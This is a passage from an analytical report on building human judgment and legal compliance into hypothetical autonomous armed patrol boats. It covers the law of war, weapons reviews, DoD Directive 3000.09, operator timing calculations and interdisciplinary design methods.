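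If it works, operators will see prototypes while the design can still change, and late software fixes will become cheaper because releases will be frequent. Much depends on which operators take part. Enthusiasts who volunteer to try new drones will tolerate a console that would baffle an ordinary sailor, and they may like a feature that adds to everyone else's workload.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's organizers want it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs authorization from Congress. The organizers wrote in a memo of 30 November 2026 that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has.

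By 4 December 2026, one of their first deadlines, they were to give the services directions on robotics career fields and ratings, the Navy's name for enlisted occupations. A recognized occupation would give developers a definite group of sailors to design for and recruit for trials. It would also require the services to describe the job, including how many vehicles one person supervises, while the consoles and the software are still changing.

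## Law, policy and ethics as design requirements

The number of boats one person supervises is partly a legal matter, because an operator who has no time to tell a fishing skiff from an attack craft can't help her navy obey the law. The law of war binds states and the people who fight for them, not software. Although it has no rules about screens, its rules on attacks depend on what people know and how long they have to use that knowledge, and developers determine much of that years before an attack.

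### Three rules for an attack

The principle of distinction requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. As precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

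Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest written version of these rules. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts all three principles as law. The treaty's detailed rules on attacks mostly protect civilians on land. A fight between boats falls mainly under customary law, which binds states because they have long followed it as law. Customary law contains the same principles and also exempts small coastal fishing boats from attack unless they take part in hostilities.

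On the hypothetical patrol ship, distinction depends largely on the 35 seconds the operator spends judging what a craft is. Proportionality matters if the craft is an attacker but three skiffs are fishing behind it, in the gun's line of fire. One precaution might be to look at the craft again from astern. If there is no armed conflict, narrower rules on self-defense apply, and the ship's rules of engagement have to reflect them.

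Developers may not realize how much they influence what is legally "feasible", which depends on the circumstances at the time, including the equipment. If the console can't show a view from astern in time, the crew hasn't broken the law by acting without one. A developer who chooses a cheap camera mount can therefore lower the standard of care legally required of a crew ten years later.

The Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if that person's status is in doubt. In 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual. The boats' software must therefore never treat "unknown" as partial grounds for attack, for example by moving an unidentified craft up a list of targets.

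### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed.

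A weapons review assesses a weapon in its expected use rather than in each attack. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a crew can direct it at a military target. A rifle passes, although a soldier can use it to commit a crime. The gun on the hypothetical boat would probably pass easily, since navies have mounted similar guns for decades. The software that labels and tracks craft is harder to review because its reliability may change with the light, the sea and the operating mode. The reviewing lawyer needs to know how often the software mistakes a skiff for an attacker at night and what the officer sees when it does.

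Legal reviewers may have little time. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo under which lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued the guidance in November, so anyone relying on the ten-day period should check the newer text. The memo doesn't cover patrol boats. Ten days is enough time to read a file but far too little to run a missing night trial. A developer that has kept its task analysis and test records in order would have an advantage under such a rule, because the ten days begin when the information arrives.

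### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a design

Most of the text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) consists of duties. The first is to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds officials rather than companies, so a developer meets these duties through its contract.

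Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example by seeing clearly which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The handover panel described earlier, which lists what the operator must now do, would partly meet these requirements.

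Testing must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. For the invented boats, someone should play an attacker who has learned that the software treats a fishing net as a sign that a boat is harmless, and who drapes one over the bow. The services must also test changes made after the first operational test and certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. The relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology, which in practice requires a record of the information the software and the crew had at each moment.

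Legal review covers the acquisition of a weapon and its modification. Most autonomous weapons also need two approvals, each from three senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

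A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs this approval. The armed boat with its three original modes is exempt because an officer selects every target. If a later software release added the 60-second veto mode, the boat would lose its exemption, and the navy would need the senior officials' approval before starting formal development of that release.

The program office might claim one of two other exemptions. Weapons that an operator supervises need no senior review if they defend a crewed ship against urgent or massed attacks, or defend an uncrewed vessel on operations. But both exemptions cover only "materiel targets", a term that fits an incoming missile much better than a speedboat with four people aboard. Officials who rely on an exemption must document why, once before development and once before fielding. A careful program office would seek the review, because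 if it wrongly assumed it was exempt, it could end up with a finished mode that nobody may use.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, which leaves a gap here too, because the officer may decide to fire the fourth boat's gun based on a picture from one of the three unarmed boats. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, the labeling software on all four boats would need review. A developer can follow this argument under the current policy by testing the label to the same standard on every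 boat that can supply one.

### Judgment, control and oversight

Governments and campaigners agree that people must keep some role in the use of force, but they describe that role in different words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several official versions. The table adds the position that Australia presented to other governments in 2019 and may since have revised.

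| Wording | Where it appears | What a developer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | US directive, 2023 | Appropriate for which decision, and who decides that? |
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners; also British policy, which adds "context-appropriate human involvement" | What would make control meaningless? |
| "Appropriate human oversight" | British military rules, 2024 | Can the overseer stop the weapon, or only watch? |
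| "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | NATO principles, 2021 | Who is responsible at each step? |
| A "system of control" across the weapon's life | Australia, 2019 | Which control catches a mistake that an earlier one missed? |

A British campaign group named after Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The US government prefers "judgment", partly because "control" suggests operating a weapon by hand. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US phrase covers broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

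Commentators disagree about whether the two phrases differ in substance. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, treated them as equivalents in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Bloomberg report carried by NDTV describes the US policy as falling far short of what supporters of meaningful human control seek. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

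In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" more precise by setting two conditions for it. The system must respond to the facts and reasons that matter to the people in charge, and at least one person must both understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for the result. Neither condition requires anyone to press a button for each shot. The Patriot software of 2003 arguably failed the first condition, because its missile criteria took no account of how unlikely such missiles were in Iraq. If the crew didn't know about this weakness, the second condition wasn't met either.

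Critics object that words like "appropriate" and "meaningful" let an official approve almost anything. The United States replied in a 2018 paper that no single level of judgment could suit every weapon, domain and function, so the level has to depend on context. That argument is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defense and patrol boats, but much less convincing for a contract. The vagueness does harm mainly when it remains in the specification. By the time a company writes software for the hypothetical boats, it knows the weapon, the coast and the kinds of craft that fish there, and the buyer can state what "appropriate" means in those conditions.

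### Where US policy stood in December 2026

The June presidential memorandum's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by 2 December. An unpublished version could exist, but the defense secretary has to notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days. In October, Daniels still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the department's term, which is weak evidence that the 2023 wording remained in use. A bidder should ask the program office in writing which version governs its contract.

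The White House memorandum's order to update the directive calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it doesn't mention human judgment. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If a new directive adopts that definition, lost links will be a problem, since nobody can monitor or correct a boat that has stopped transmitting. The simplest solution would be the existing rule that locks the invented boat's gun when the link is lost.

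The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, points toward more autonomy but doesn't authorize a particular weapon. According to the Bloomberg report, a new chapter on the future warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. Because the doctrine is unpublished, a company may have to design systems for users whose procedures it can't read.

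The Senate's version of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would turn some of the directive's testing rules for autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what the required human judgment would consist of. Still, if the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive. Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, supports a law that makes people central to decisions about using force.

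The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposes definitions for the levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The levels are based on danger rather than judgment, and the definitions don't specify what a person must do at either level. The hypothetical armed boat would be at Level 2 in every mode, whether an officer chose each target or only had a veto.

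Other parts of the bill would be more useful to an engineer. Before fielding a weapon, officials would have to verify that trials had shown its interface and training let people exercise judgment. Each approval would expire after three years. Testers could require extra tests for each new or revised operating state, which would presumably include a new mode. But the bill has a broad exception for a weapon that no one continuously monitors, if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objects within 30 days.

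None of this was settled by December. Negotiators were still working on the final defense bill in late 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes. His proposals may therefore return even if they fail this year.

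### From a norm to a requirement

An engineer can't test "appropriate levels of human judgment" as it stands. For the gun on the invented boat, a lawyer and an engineer could narrow it by agreeing on five things: the decision (firing at one craft), the person (an authorized officer), what she must know, how long she must have, and what happens if she does nothing. The result might read:

"The gun shall fire only after the authorized officer has seen a picture of the selected craft no more than five seconds old, has had at least 20 seconds to study it, and has approved the shot. If she does not approve it, the gun shall stay locked."

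A tester can check every part of that with a clock and a log. The numbers are invented, and the 20-second figure would need support from trials with real officers. With that support, passing the test would show that the design had left room for judgment, which is what the directive requires of designers. It wouldn't prove that anyone had exercised judgment, because an officer may approve out of habit.

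The table treats some other norms the same way.

| Norm | Requirement for the invented boats | Check | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction, in case of doubt | The officer cannot select a craft labeled "unknown" until she records a reason | Try to select one without a reason | Whether the reason is good enough |
| Proportionality | The console marks every vessel and person detected near the line of fire, and any area not checked | Place test skiffs there and count those it misses | Whether the expected harm is excessive |
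| Precautions: calling off an attack | The gun stops within one second of receiving a stop order | Time it in every mode | Noticing that something has changed |
| Directive: limits of time and area | The gun locks outside the area and period the commander set | Steer a target across the boundary | Choosing sensible limits |
| Directive: auditable technology | The log stores what the officer saw, with times | Reconstruct a trial shot from the log alone | Judging whether she acted properly |

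The stop order shows how the wording of a requirement can fail to capture the norm behind it. "Within one second of receiving" leaves out the link delay, so a boat with a four-second delay could pass the test and still fire for five seconds after the officer pressed the stop button. Measuring from the button press would be closer to the rule's purpose.

CNA, which runs the US Navy's Center for Naval Analyses, sorted 559 risk elements into 13 dimensions in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), as a step toward turning policies and ethical principles into engineering requirements. A list that long is useful mostly for catching omissions. The team for the invented boats could classify each element as a requirement with a test, a rule for the crew, a question for the lawyer, or "not applicable" with a reason. At an hour each, that would take one person about 14 weeks. A tired team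 might mark elements "not applicable" too quickly, or treat a completed list as proof that the boat is safe to arm.

Developers shouldn't expect the Pentagon to turn its AI ethics principles into concrete, testable requirements for them. The directive makes the department's chief AI office partly responsible for that work, but the responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to a GAO report that Military Times summarized in October. GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of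 the projects were at an early stage, but the results suggest that the principles often don't make it into specifications.

### Sixty seconds at 20 meters per second

Time is the part of human judgment that engineers can calculate most easily. In another invented case, the armed boat's camera gets a usable picture of a fast craft at 2,000 meters, and someone must decide what to do before it comes within 800 meters. The craft closes at 20 meters per second, about 39 knots. It covers the 1,200 meters in 60 seconds. The data link uses up 4 of those seconds, and the operator needs 15 to turn her attention from another boat, which leaves 41 seconds to judge. In general,

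judging time = (first distance − last distance) / closing speed − link delay − attention time

At 40 meters per second, the craft takes only 30 seconds, and the same delays leave 11 seconds for judgment. Doubling the speed removes almost three quarters of the judgment time because it halves the travel time but doesn't shorten the delays.

The operator needs about 35 seconds to identify a craft. She has 41 seconds if it closes at 20 meters per second, but too little time if it closes faster than about 22. She also can't authorize fire. In the earlier task analysis, her report took 10 seconds with the improved console, and the captain needed a minute to hear it and decide. If the officer who authorizes fire needs as long, the whole sequence takes 124 seconds, including the delays. The boat would then have to get its picture at about 3,300 meters for a craft closing at 20 meters per second,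 and at nearly 5,800 meters for one closing at 40. The design therefore fails even at the lower speed.

A better camera would help, but haze and waves will make it ineffective on some days. Cutting the link delay to one second gains three seconds. Opening the right picture automatically might cut the attention time from 15 seconds to 5. At 40 meters per second, the two changes together would give the operator 24 seconds, still short of the 35 she needs.

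The boat's own movement matters more. Few small craft reach 40 meters per second, but one traveling at 25 closes at 40 if the boat is heading toward it at 15. The table does not include the time the boat needs to turn or stop.

| What the armed boat does | Closing speed | Time from 2,000 m to 800 m | Left to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps heading toward the craft | 40 m/s | 30 s | 11 s |
| Stops | 25 m/s | 48 s | 29 s |
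| Turns and runs | 10 m/s | 120 s | 101 s |

Turning away provides almost all of the 105 seconds needed for the operator to identify and report the craft and for the officer to decide. It takes a few lines of software and moves the gun farther from people who may be fishermen. It doesn't help if the craft is heading for the patrol ship, because then the ship's course and speed determine the time available. The developer could therefore make turning away the default whenever the expected judging time falls below 35 seconds, and let the operator cancel it.

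The officer can also decide some things earlier. If she knows the boat is entering a strait where attacks have happened, she can watch its camera in advance, which removes the attention delay and most of the report. She might also approve fire in advance at any craft that crosses a certain line. That saves the most time, but she would be relying on a line on a chart without judging the craft itself, and a skiff with a jammed throttle could cross it. Approving fire in advance might also change the weapon's category, because the software would pick the individual target.

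Letting the gun fire automatically when time runs out changes what happens if nobody has made a judgment, but gives no one more time to make one. Navies accept automatic fire against missiles because a missile has nobody aboard and flies too fast to be mistaken for a fishing boat. With small craft, the main difficulty is telling hostile boats from civilian ones, so the time budget should limit when the gun can be used. If the crew can't have the minimum judging time, the gun stays locked, and the navy relies on distance, warnings or the ship's own defenses.

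As with handovers, the times should be measured with tired operators. At 20 meters per second, an operator who needs 25 seconds to shift her attention at the end of a watch has 31 seconds left, which is not enough to identify one craft.

### What no requirement can capture

Some parts of the law are hard to turn into design requirements because applying them requires judgment rather than measurement. "Excessive" harm, for example, has no unit of measurement. A developer could program a ratio of expected civilian deaths to attackers, but someone would have to choose the ratio, and the gun would apply it equally to an attacker about to ram a hospital ship and one fleeing with an empty magazine. Software can count the skiffs behind the target, but someone who knows the purpose of the attack and will be accountable for it must judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

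A deeper objection is that no design makes it acceptable to let a machine decide to kill. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons that do so "morally repugnant" and wants them banned. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that also want a ban. Some of their reasons concern outcomes, such as accidents and having no one to hold accountable, but many also hold that killing respects human life only if a person has understood and decided on the death. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made a similar argument to NOTUS, saying that lethal decisions require a conscience as well as an algorithm.

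The US government replied in a 2018 paper that automated functions can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This is a strong answer to the worry that the wrong people will die, at least where tests support it, and refusing a more accurate weapon would lead to more deaths. It doesn't answer people who object to delegating the decision to kill, because they can accept that the software makes half as many mistakes as a tired officer and still think the delegation is wrong. Defenders also point out that people have long used weapons, such as mines, that kill without a person deciding each case. But most countries have banned antipersonnel mines, so the comparison also supports opponents.

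Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. Engineers can turn each of those limits into a design requirement.

Suppliers also have moral views. Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon uses, had a dispute with the department in 2026 over fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg. The company argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough and that people should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could in principle resolve the first objection but not the second.

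A developer with such an objection has limited room to act on it inside the product. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on, and orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The navy must therefore control the lock on the hypothetical boat's gun. A company that will not build the veto mode should either say so in its bid or decline to bid.

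The objection to delegated killing limits what designers may build. It rules out the veto mode, however good the display is. It does not rule out the boat's original three modes, though a strict opponent may be uneasy about Patrol mode, in which the software suggests a label and an officer approves it. An officer who has approved a hundred labels without finding a mistake may be deciding very little.

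## How engineers, ethicists and lawyers can work together from the start

A lawyer who first sees the hypothetical armed boat when it is finished can approve it, restrict its use or reject it, but she can seldom change how it shares decisions with its crew. Suppose the software gives the officer eight seconds with a picture before approving a shot, and the lawyer thinks the officer needs 20. An engineer could have changed that figure in an afternoon three years earlier, but now the lawyer's only remedy may be a rule that keeps the gun locked near fishing grounds.

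Galdorisi wants developers to build in the right degree of autonomy from the start. He quotes a call in The Economist for engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers to collaborate more, because each group would write very different rules on its own.

Letendre (2020) explains in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* why engineers can no longer build a system and leave lawyers to judge it afterwards. Autonomy moves decisions to the machine, but people are still expected to assess and apply the law of war. Letendre, a lawyer and dean of the faculty at the US Air Force Academy, wants both professions to learn the basics of each other's language. She wrote this article for lawyers and, because few engineers read law reviews, published a companion piece for engineers in the proceedings of an unmanned aircraft conference.

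The article suggests questions for lawyers to ask, such as how a weapon's autonomy changes with its mission and surroundings, and how the weapon has been tested. Letendre wants commanders to bring both professions together while requirements are still being written.

Familiar words can cause more trouble than jargon. When an engineer on the hypothetical boats reports that the software "identifies" attack craft, he means that its labels matched the right answers in a test, but a lawyer may think that someone has established that the craft are lawful targets. She may also take "no fishing boat misidentified in 50 trials" to mean that the software never makes this mistake. Software that misidentifies one fishing boat in 20 would still have about an 8 percent chance of completing 50 trials without an error.

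In *New Capabilities in Warfare* (2012), Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson argue that complicated weapons need legal reviews that draw on several disciplines. Developers should know the legal principles, and lawyers should know how forces will use the weapon, so that they can turn a technical weakness into a workable rule. For example, if an unmanned boat's cameras fail against a low sun, a lawyer who knows that the boat patrols at dawn can ask for a limit on using its gun at that hour. This is a good argument for better reviews, but it doesn't prove that early advice produces better weapons. That would be hard to test because a navy would have to build the same boat with and without the advice.

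### Seven stages of the patrol-boat program

At the concept stage, the hypothetical navy knows only that it can't see small craft at night. Operators describe what happens on a real watch, including what goes wrong. Engineers suggest sensors and vehicles, and a human factors specialist estimates how many people the job will take. The lawyer asks whether the boats will work in peacetime, in armed conflict or in both, since the rules on the use of force differ. The ethicist's most useful question is whether any boat needs a gun, because few people will want to reopen that decision later.

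Lawyers and engineers turn legal duties into testable requirements. Human factors specialists supply task times and error rates, and operators say which of these figures are realistic at the end of a watch. Ethicists look for people the requirements leave out, such as fishermen whose boats carry no transponder.

A system's architecture, meaning its main parts and the connections between them, has legal consequences. If engineers put the labeling software and the gun control in one program, a later update could let a label trigger a shot. If they keep the two apart and route every shot through the officer's console, a change to the labels alone can't do that. The human factors specialist drafts the table of modes, and operators walk through it. The lawyer works out each mode's weapon category, and the ethicist asks who would answer for a mistake in each mode.

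Once there is a prototype, operators can use its console while the human factors specialist notes where they hesitate and the engineers fix what they can. The lawyer should take a turn as the approving officer, because 20 seconds feels much shorter at a console than it does on paper. The ethicist can collect objections from sailors who won't raise them in front of their captain.

Before formal testing, the lawyer lists the evidence the weapons review will need, so that engineers can collect it during the tests. Operators perform the tasks, and the human factors specialist classifies their errors. The ethicist checks that the tests include enough situations in which firing would be wrong.

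Before the navy fields the system, a lawyer who did not help with the design completes the weapons review. Engineers list the known faults, and the human factors specialist works with operators to cover them in training. The ethicist records any objection that the navy has decided to leave unresolved.

After delivery, engineers describe how each update changes who does what, and the human factors specialist decides which tasks to analyze again. Operators report how crews use the boats in practice, which may differ from the manual. The lawyer decides whether an update reopens the weapons review. Once a year, the ethicist looks for shifts in responsibility that no single update would reveal.

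| Stage | Record | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The need, the expected setting and the reasons for arming a boat | The admiral who asked for the boats |
| Requirements | Each requirement, the norm behind it and its test | Program manager |
| Architecture | The table of modes, with a legal category for each | Program manager, with the chief engineer's advice |
| Prototype | Changes made and changes refused, with reasons | Program manager, but the human factors specialist can block a console that fails a critical task |
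| Test | Results, failures and conditions that nobody tested | A test director who does not report to the program manager |
| Fielding | The weapons review and the accepted risks | The official who authorizes fielding |
| Update | What changed and which reviews it reopened | Program manager, except that the reviewing lawyer decides on the legal review |

Who should settle a dispute depends on its subject as well as its stage. If the engineer and the human factors specialist disagree about how long a sailor needs for a task, they should run a trial instead of asking a manager. A program manager can't overrule a lawyer on what the law forbids, though he can ask a more senior lawyer. Disputes about values should go to the official who will be accountable for the weapon, and that official should sign the reasons for the decision. The ethicist has no good claim to a veto, since nobody appointed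 her to decide what the navy may do, but she should be able to send a written objection to the program manager's superiors.

### Australia's method and its first uses

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan et al., 2020) documents Australia's approach in some detail. It describes a 2019 workshop in Canberra that drew 104 people from 45 organizations. Participants posted claims on an online platform, voted on them, and attached evidence for and against. In earlier uses of the platform, which Devitt disclosed was her own, people low in a hierarchy had contributed more ideas than their superiors. That would help a team that needs sailors to criticize an admiral's plan. The organizers sorted the results into 20 topics under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability.

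They also developed three tools. One is a checklist in which a project team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI will support and how it will work with operators, including safeguards against misuse. The team must then name its ethical or legal framework, bring in experts and plan its testing.

The second tool is a risk matrix. According to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), it records each activity, the ethical topic, the planned actions, the deadline, the person responsible and the current status. It also includes the risk "to the project objectives" if nobody deals with the issue. A team could therefore rate harm to a fisherman as low risk if it wouldn't delay the project. The patrol-boat team should add a column for who might get hurt.

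The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for projects above a certain level of ethical risk. In it, a contractor explains how its software will meet the government's legal and ethical requirements, and the weapons review can use this explanation. The plan could have more force than the other two tools because a buyer can require it under the contract. But it was a draft when the report came out, and Devitt and colleagues stress that they were reporting the views of a workshop, not official policy. When it released the findings, the Australian Department of Defence (2021) described the aim as better communication between software engineers, integrators and operators, but did not include lawyers or ethicists in that list.

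*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes the first formal use of the method. The researchers applied it to a hypothetical control system that would let one operator manage many uncrewed vehicles. The system was based on a research prototype called Allied IMPACT, with which a single operator managed 17 vehicles in a 2018 exercise. Assuming about four people per vehicle, they calculate that one operator could replace 68 people. An exercise is limited support for such a large claim, and this one doesn't show who would cover the night watch or take over when several vehicles fail together.

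The study took one full-time worker about three months and used only parts of the checklist. The team interviewed six experts, two of whom also co-wrote the report, and went through all 20 topics. It wrote seven scenarios for the most serious risks, including one each on conflicting information, transferring control and overriding the system. It found gaps in defense policy on training, data and accountability for decisions made with AI.

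One finding for developers is that a less efficient algorithm that reasons more like a person may sometimes help a decision-maker more than the fastest or most accurate one. The quickest search route for the invented boats might look like aimless wandering, but if a boat searched in parallel lanes, the operator could see at once when it had gone wrong.

Since the system was imaginary, no developer had to accept or refuse this advice. Athena AI, a real Australian product, is a stronger test. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes it as software that alerts an operator to people and objects that forces must not attack, such as the wounded, those surrendering and anything that carries a protected symbol. From its start in 2018, the project treated "improved ethical decision making" as a measure of technical performance.

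A former military legal officer wrote scenarios about hard decisions made with limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors experts then discussed how software could support the law and how that might be coded. Their workshops produced a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also tracks ethical risks in a matrix at every milestone. Roberson and colleagues write that attention to these risks led to additions to the AI's training, and that the display shows the operator the AI's confidence and the likely blast damage.

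These are real outcomes, but they concern the process and the product's features. The article gives no figures on whether operators make better decisions with Athena AI, and an independent human factors evaluation was still part of the planned testing. Five of the article's six authors worked for the company or its project partner, the research center Trusted Autonomous Systems.

This kind of software also shows why the professions need each other. Devitt and colleagues warn that some fighters misuse protected symbols, and cite ambulances that carried bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the patrol boats' software never flagged a vessel bearing a red cross as a threat, an enemy would have a reason to paint one on. The engineer has to decide what the console shows when a vessel's symbol and behavior conflict, knowing from the lawyer that such misuse is a crime and from the operator that it happens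 anyway.

### Attempts in the United States and Europe

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) included legal and ethical advisers in its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) program from the start. The program aimed to help troops in cities tell hostile people from bystanders before meeting them. In one example from DARPA, a person walks toward a base by an unusual route. A drone warns him by loudspeaker, other drones watch his reaction, and the system then alerts a human supervisor.

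An engineer may see that reaction as useful data. An adviser could point out that a deaf man might keep walking and a frightened one might run, and that an attacker might also do either. If she raises this before the engineers design the experiment, they can include such people in it. DARPA's public descriptions of URSA cover the presence of advisers more than what the advisers changed, so the program is better evidence that the arrangement is possible than that it works.

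In 2019, Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE founded a forum on responsible technology for the European Future Combat Air System, a planned fighter that would fly with uncrewed aircraft. The forum brings together engineers, officers, officials and academics, and has drawn on IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard for handling ethical concerns during design.

A team that follows IEEE 7000 first describes how people will use a system and whom it will affect. It then asks about harms and benefits, duties, and the effect on people's character, drawing on three traditions in moral philosophy. The team ranks the values that emerge and derives requirements from them. For the invented boats, respect for fishermen's livelihoods might become a requirement that a tester can check: "The boat shall stay 200 yards from any detected net unless the operator orders it closer."

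The standard sets out the procedure but not the ranking, so two careful teams could follow it and reach different designs. The forum has published discussions and papers, but there is no finished aircraft in which to look for the forum's influence, because the aircraft wasn't due in service until about 2040. The forum also depends on a company that hopes to build the aircraft, which gives it access to the engineers but makes its independence harder to judge.

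The Dutch ELSA Lab Defence (ELSA stands for ethical, legal and societal aspects) works outside any one weapons program. Its members, who come from research institutes, universities and the military, want to develop a common method for analyzing, designing and evaluating military AI. They also study how soldiers and the public see the technology. Working outside a program should make it easier for them to be candid, but a project manager with a deadline can ignore a research lab more easily than a colleague. The lab's papers can show that a method is usable, but finding out whether it changed what a ministry bought would require procurement files.

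Schraagen notes that choosing a military target can involve hundreds of people and take months. A team that studies only the console would miss most of those people, so a broad view like the lab's has a clear advantage.

The US Naval Postgraduate School founded the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER) in 2011 to connect officers, engineers, companies and researchers, and its events have included ethics. An officer who debates lost communications links in a seminar may later write a requirement or command a ship with unmanned boats, but the seminar's influence on those decisions is almost impossible to measure.

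Research at the same school has produced a more concrete proposal. In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018), Don Brutzman and colleagues propose writing a robot's orders in a limited vocabulary so that software can check them for contradictions before launch. People can add limits that still apply when the communications link is down. The software could catch an order to search an area that another order forbids the boat to enter, but it couldn't assess whether the search was a good idea.

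Coffey (2021), in *Ethics*, a Naval War College paper, proposes spreading the ethical work across seven groups, from AI experts and designers to end users, senior leaders and support staff. A national commission on AI had accepted autonomous weapons if a person authorized their use and they were "properly designed and tested". Coffey objects that the commission barely explained what "properly" meant, and wants each group to help define it. This would keep ethics from becoming one specialist's problem, but each group could easily leave the work to the others, so a program also needs a named person responsible for each task.

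### Objections to designing together

A company can hire an ethicist and hold a workshop without changing its design. Roberson and colleagues report that Athena AI's reputation for ethical work has led to business growth, which could follow from good advice or from good publicity. A record of changed decisions is better evidence that the advice affected the design. If the patrol-boat team's log contains no altered requirement or refused proposal after two years, either the first design was very good or the team ignored its advisers.

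Advisers can also get too close to the team. A lawyer who has spent three years improving the boats will find it hard to reject them, partly because she would be rejecting her own advice. Athena AI worked extensively with a specialist firm, International Weapons Review, on its assurance framework. Such help can prepare a company for a review, but the state must still reach its own legal conclusion. The navy should therefore pay its advisers itself and give the final review to a different lawyer. The new lawyer will know less about the boats, which is one reason to keep good records.

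Secrecy limits who can take part. Backstrom and Henderson acknowledge that governments often classify the details of a weapon and split access to them, and urge lawyers, engineers and operators to find imaginative ways around this. An ethicist without a security clearance can discuss software that mistakes one fishing boat in ten for an attacker without knowing how the radar works, but she can't check that the figure is true. At least one lawyer and one human factors specialist need access to everything. Secrecy may also partly explain why published accounts of such projects describe meetings and frameworks much more often than results.

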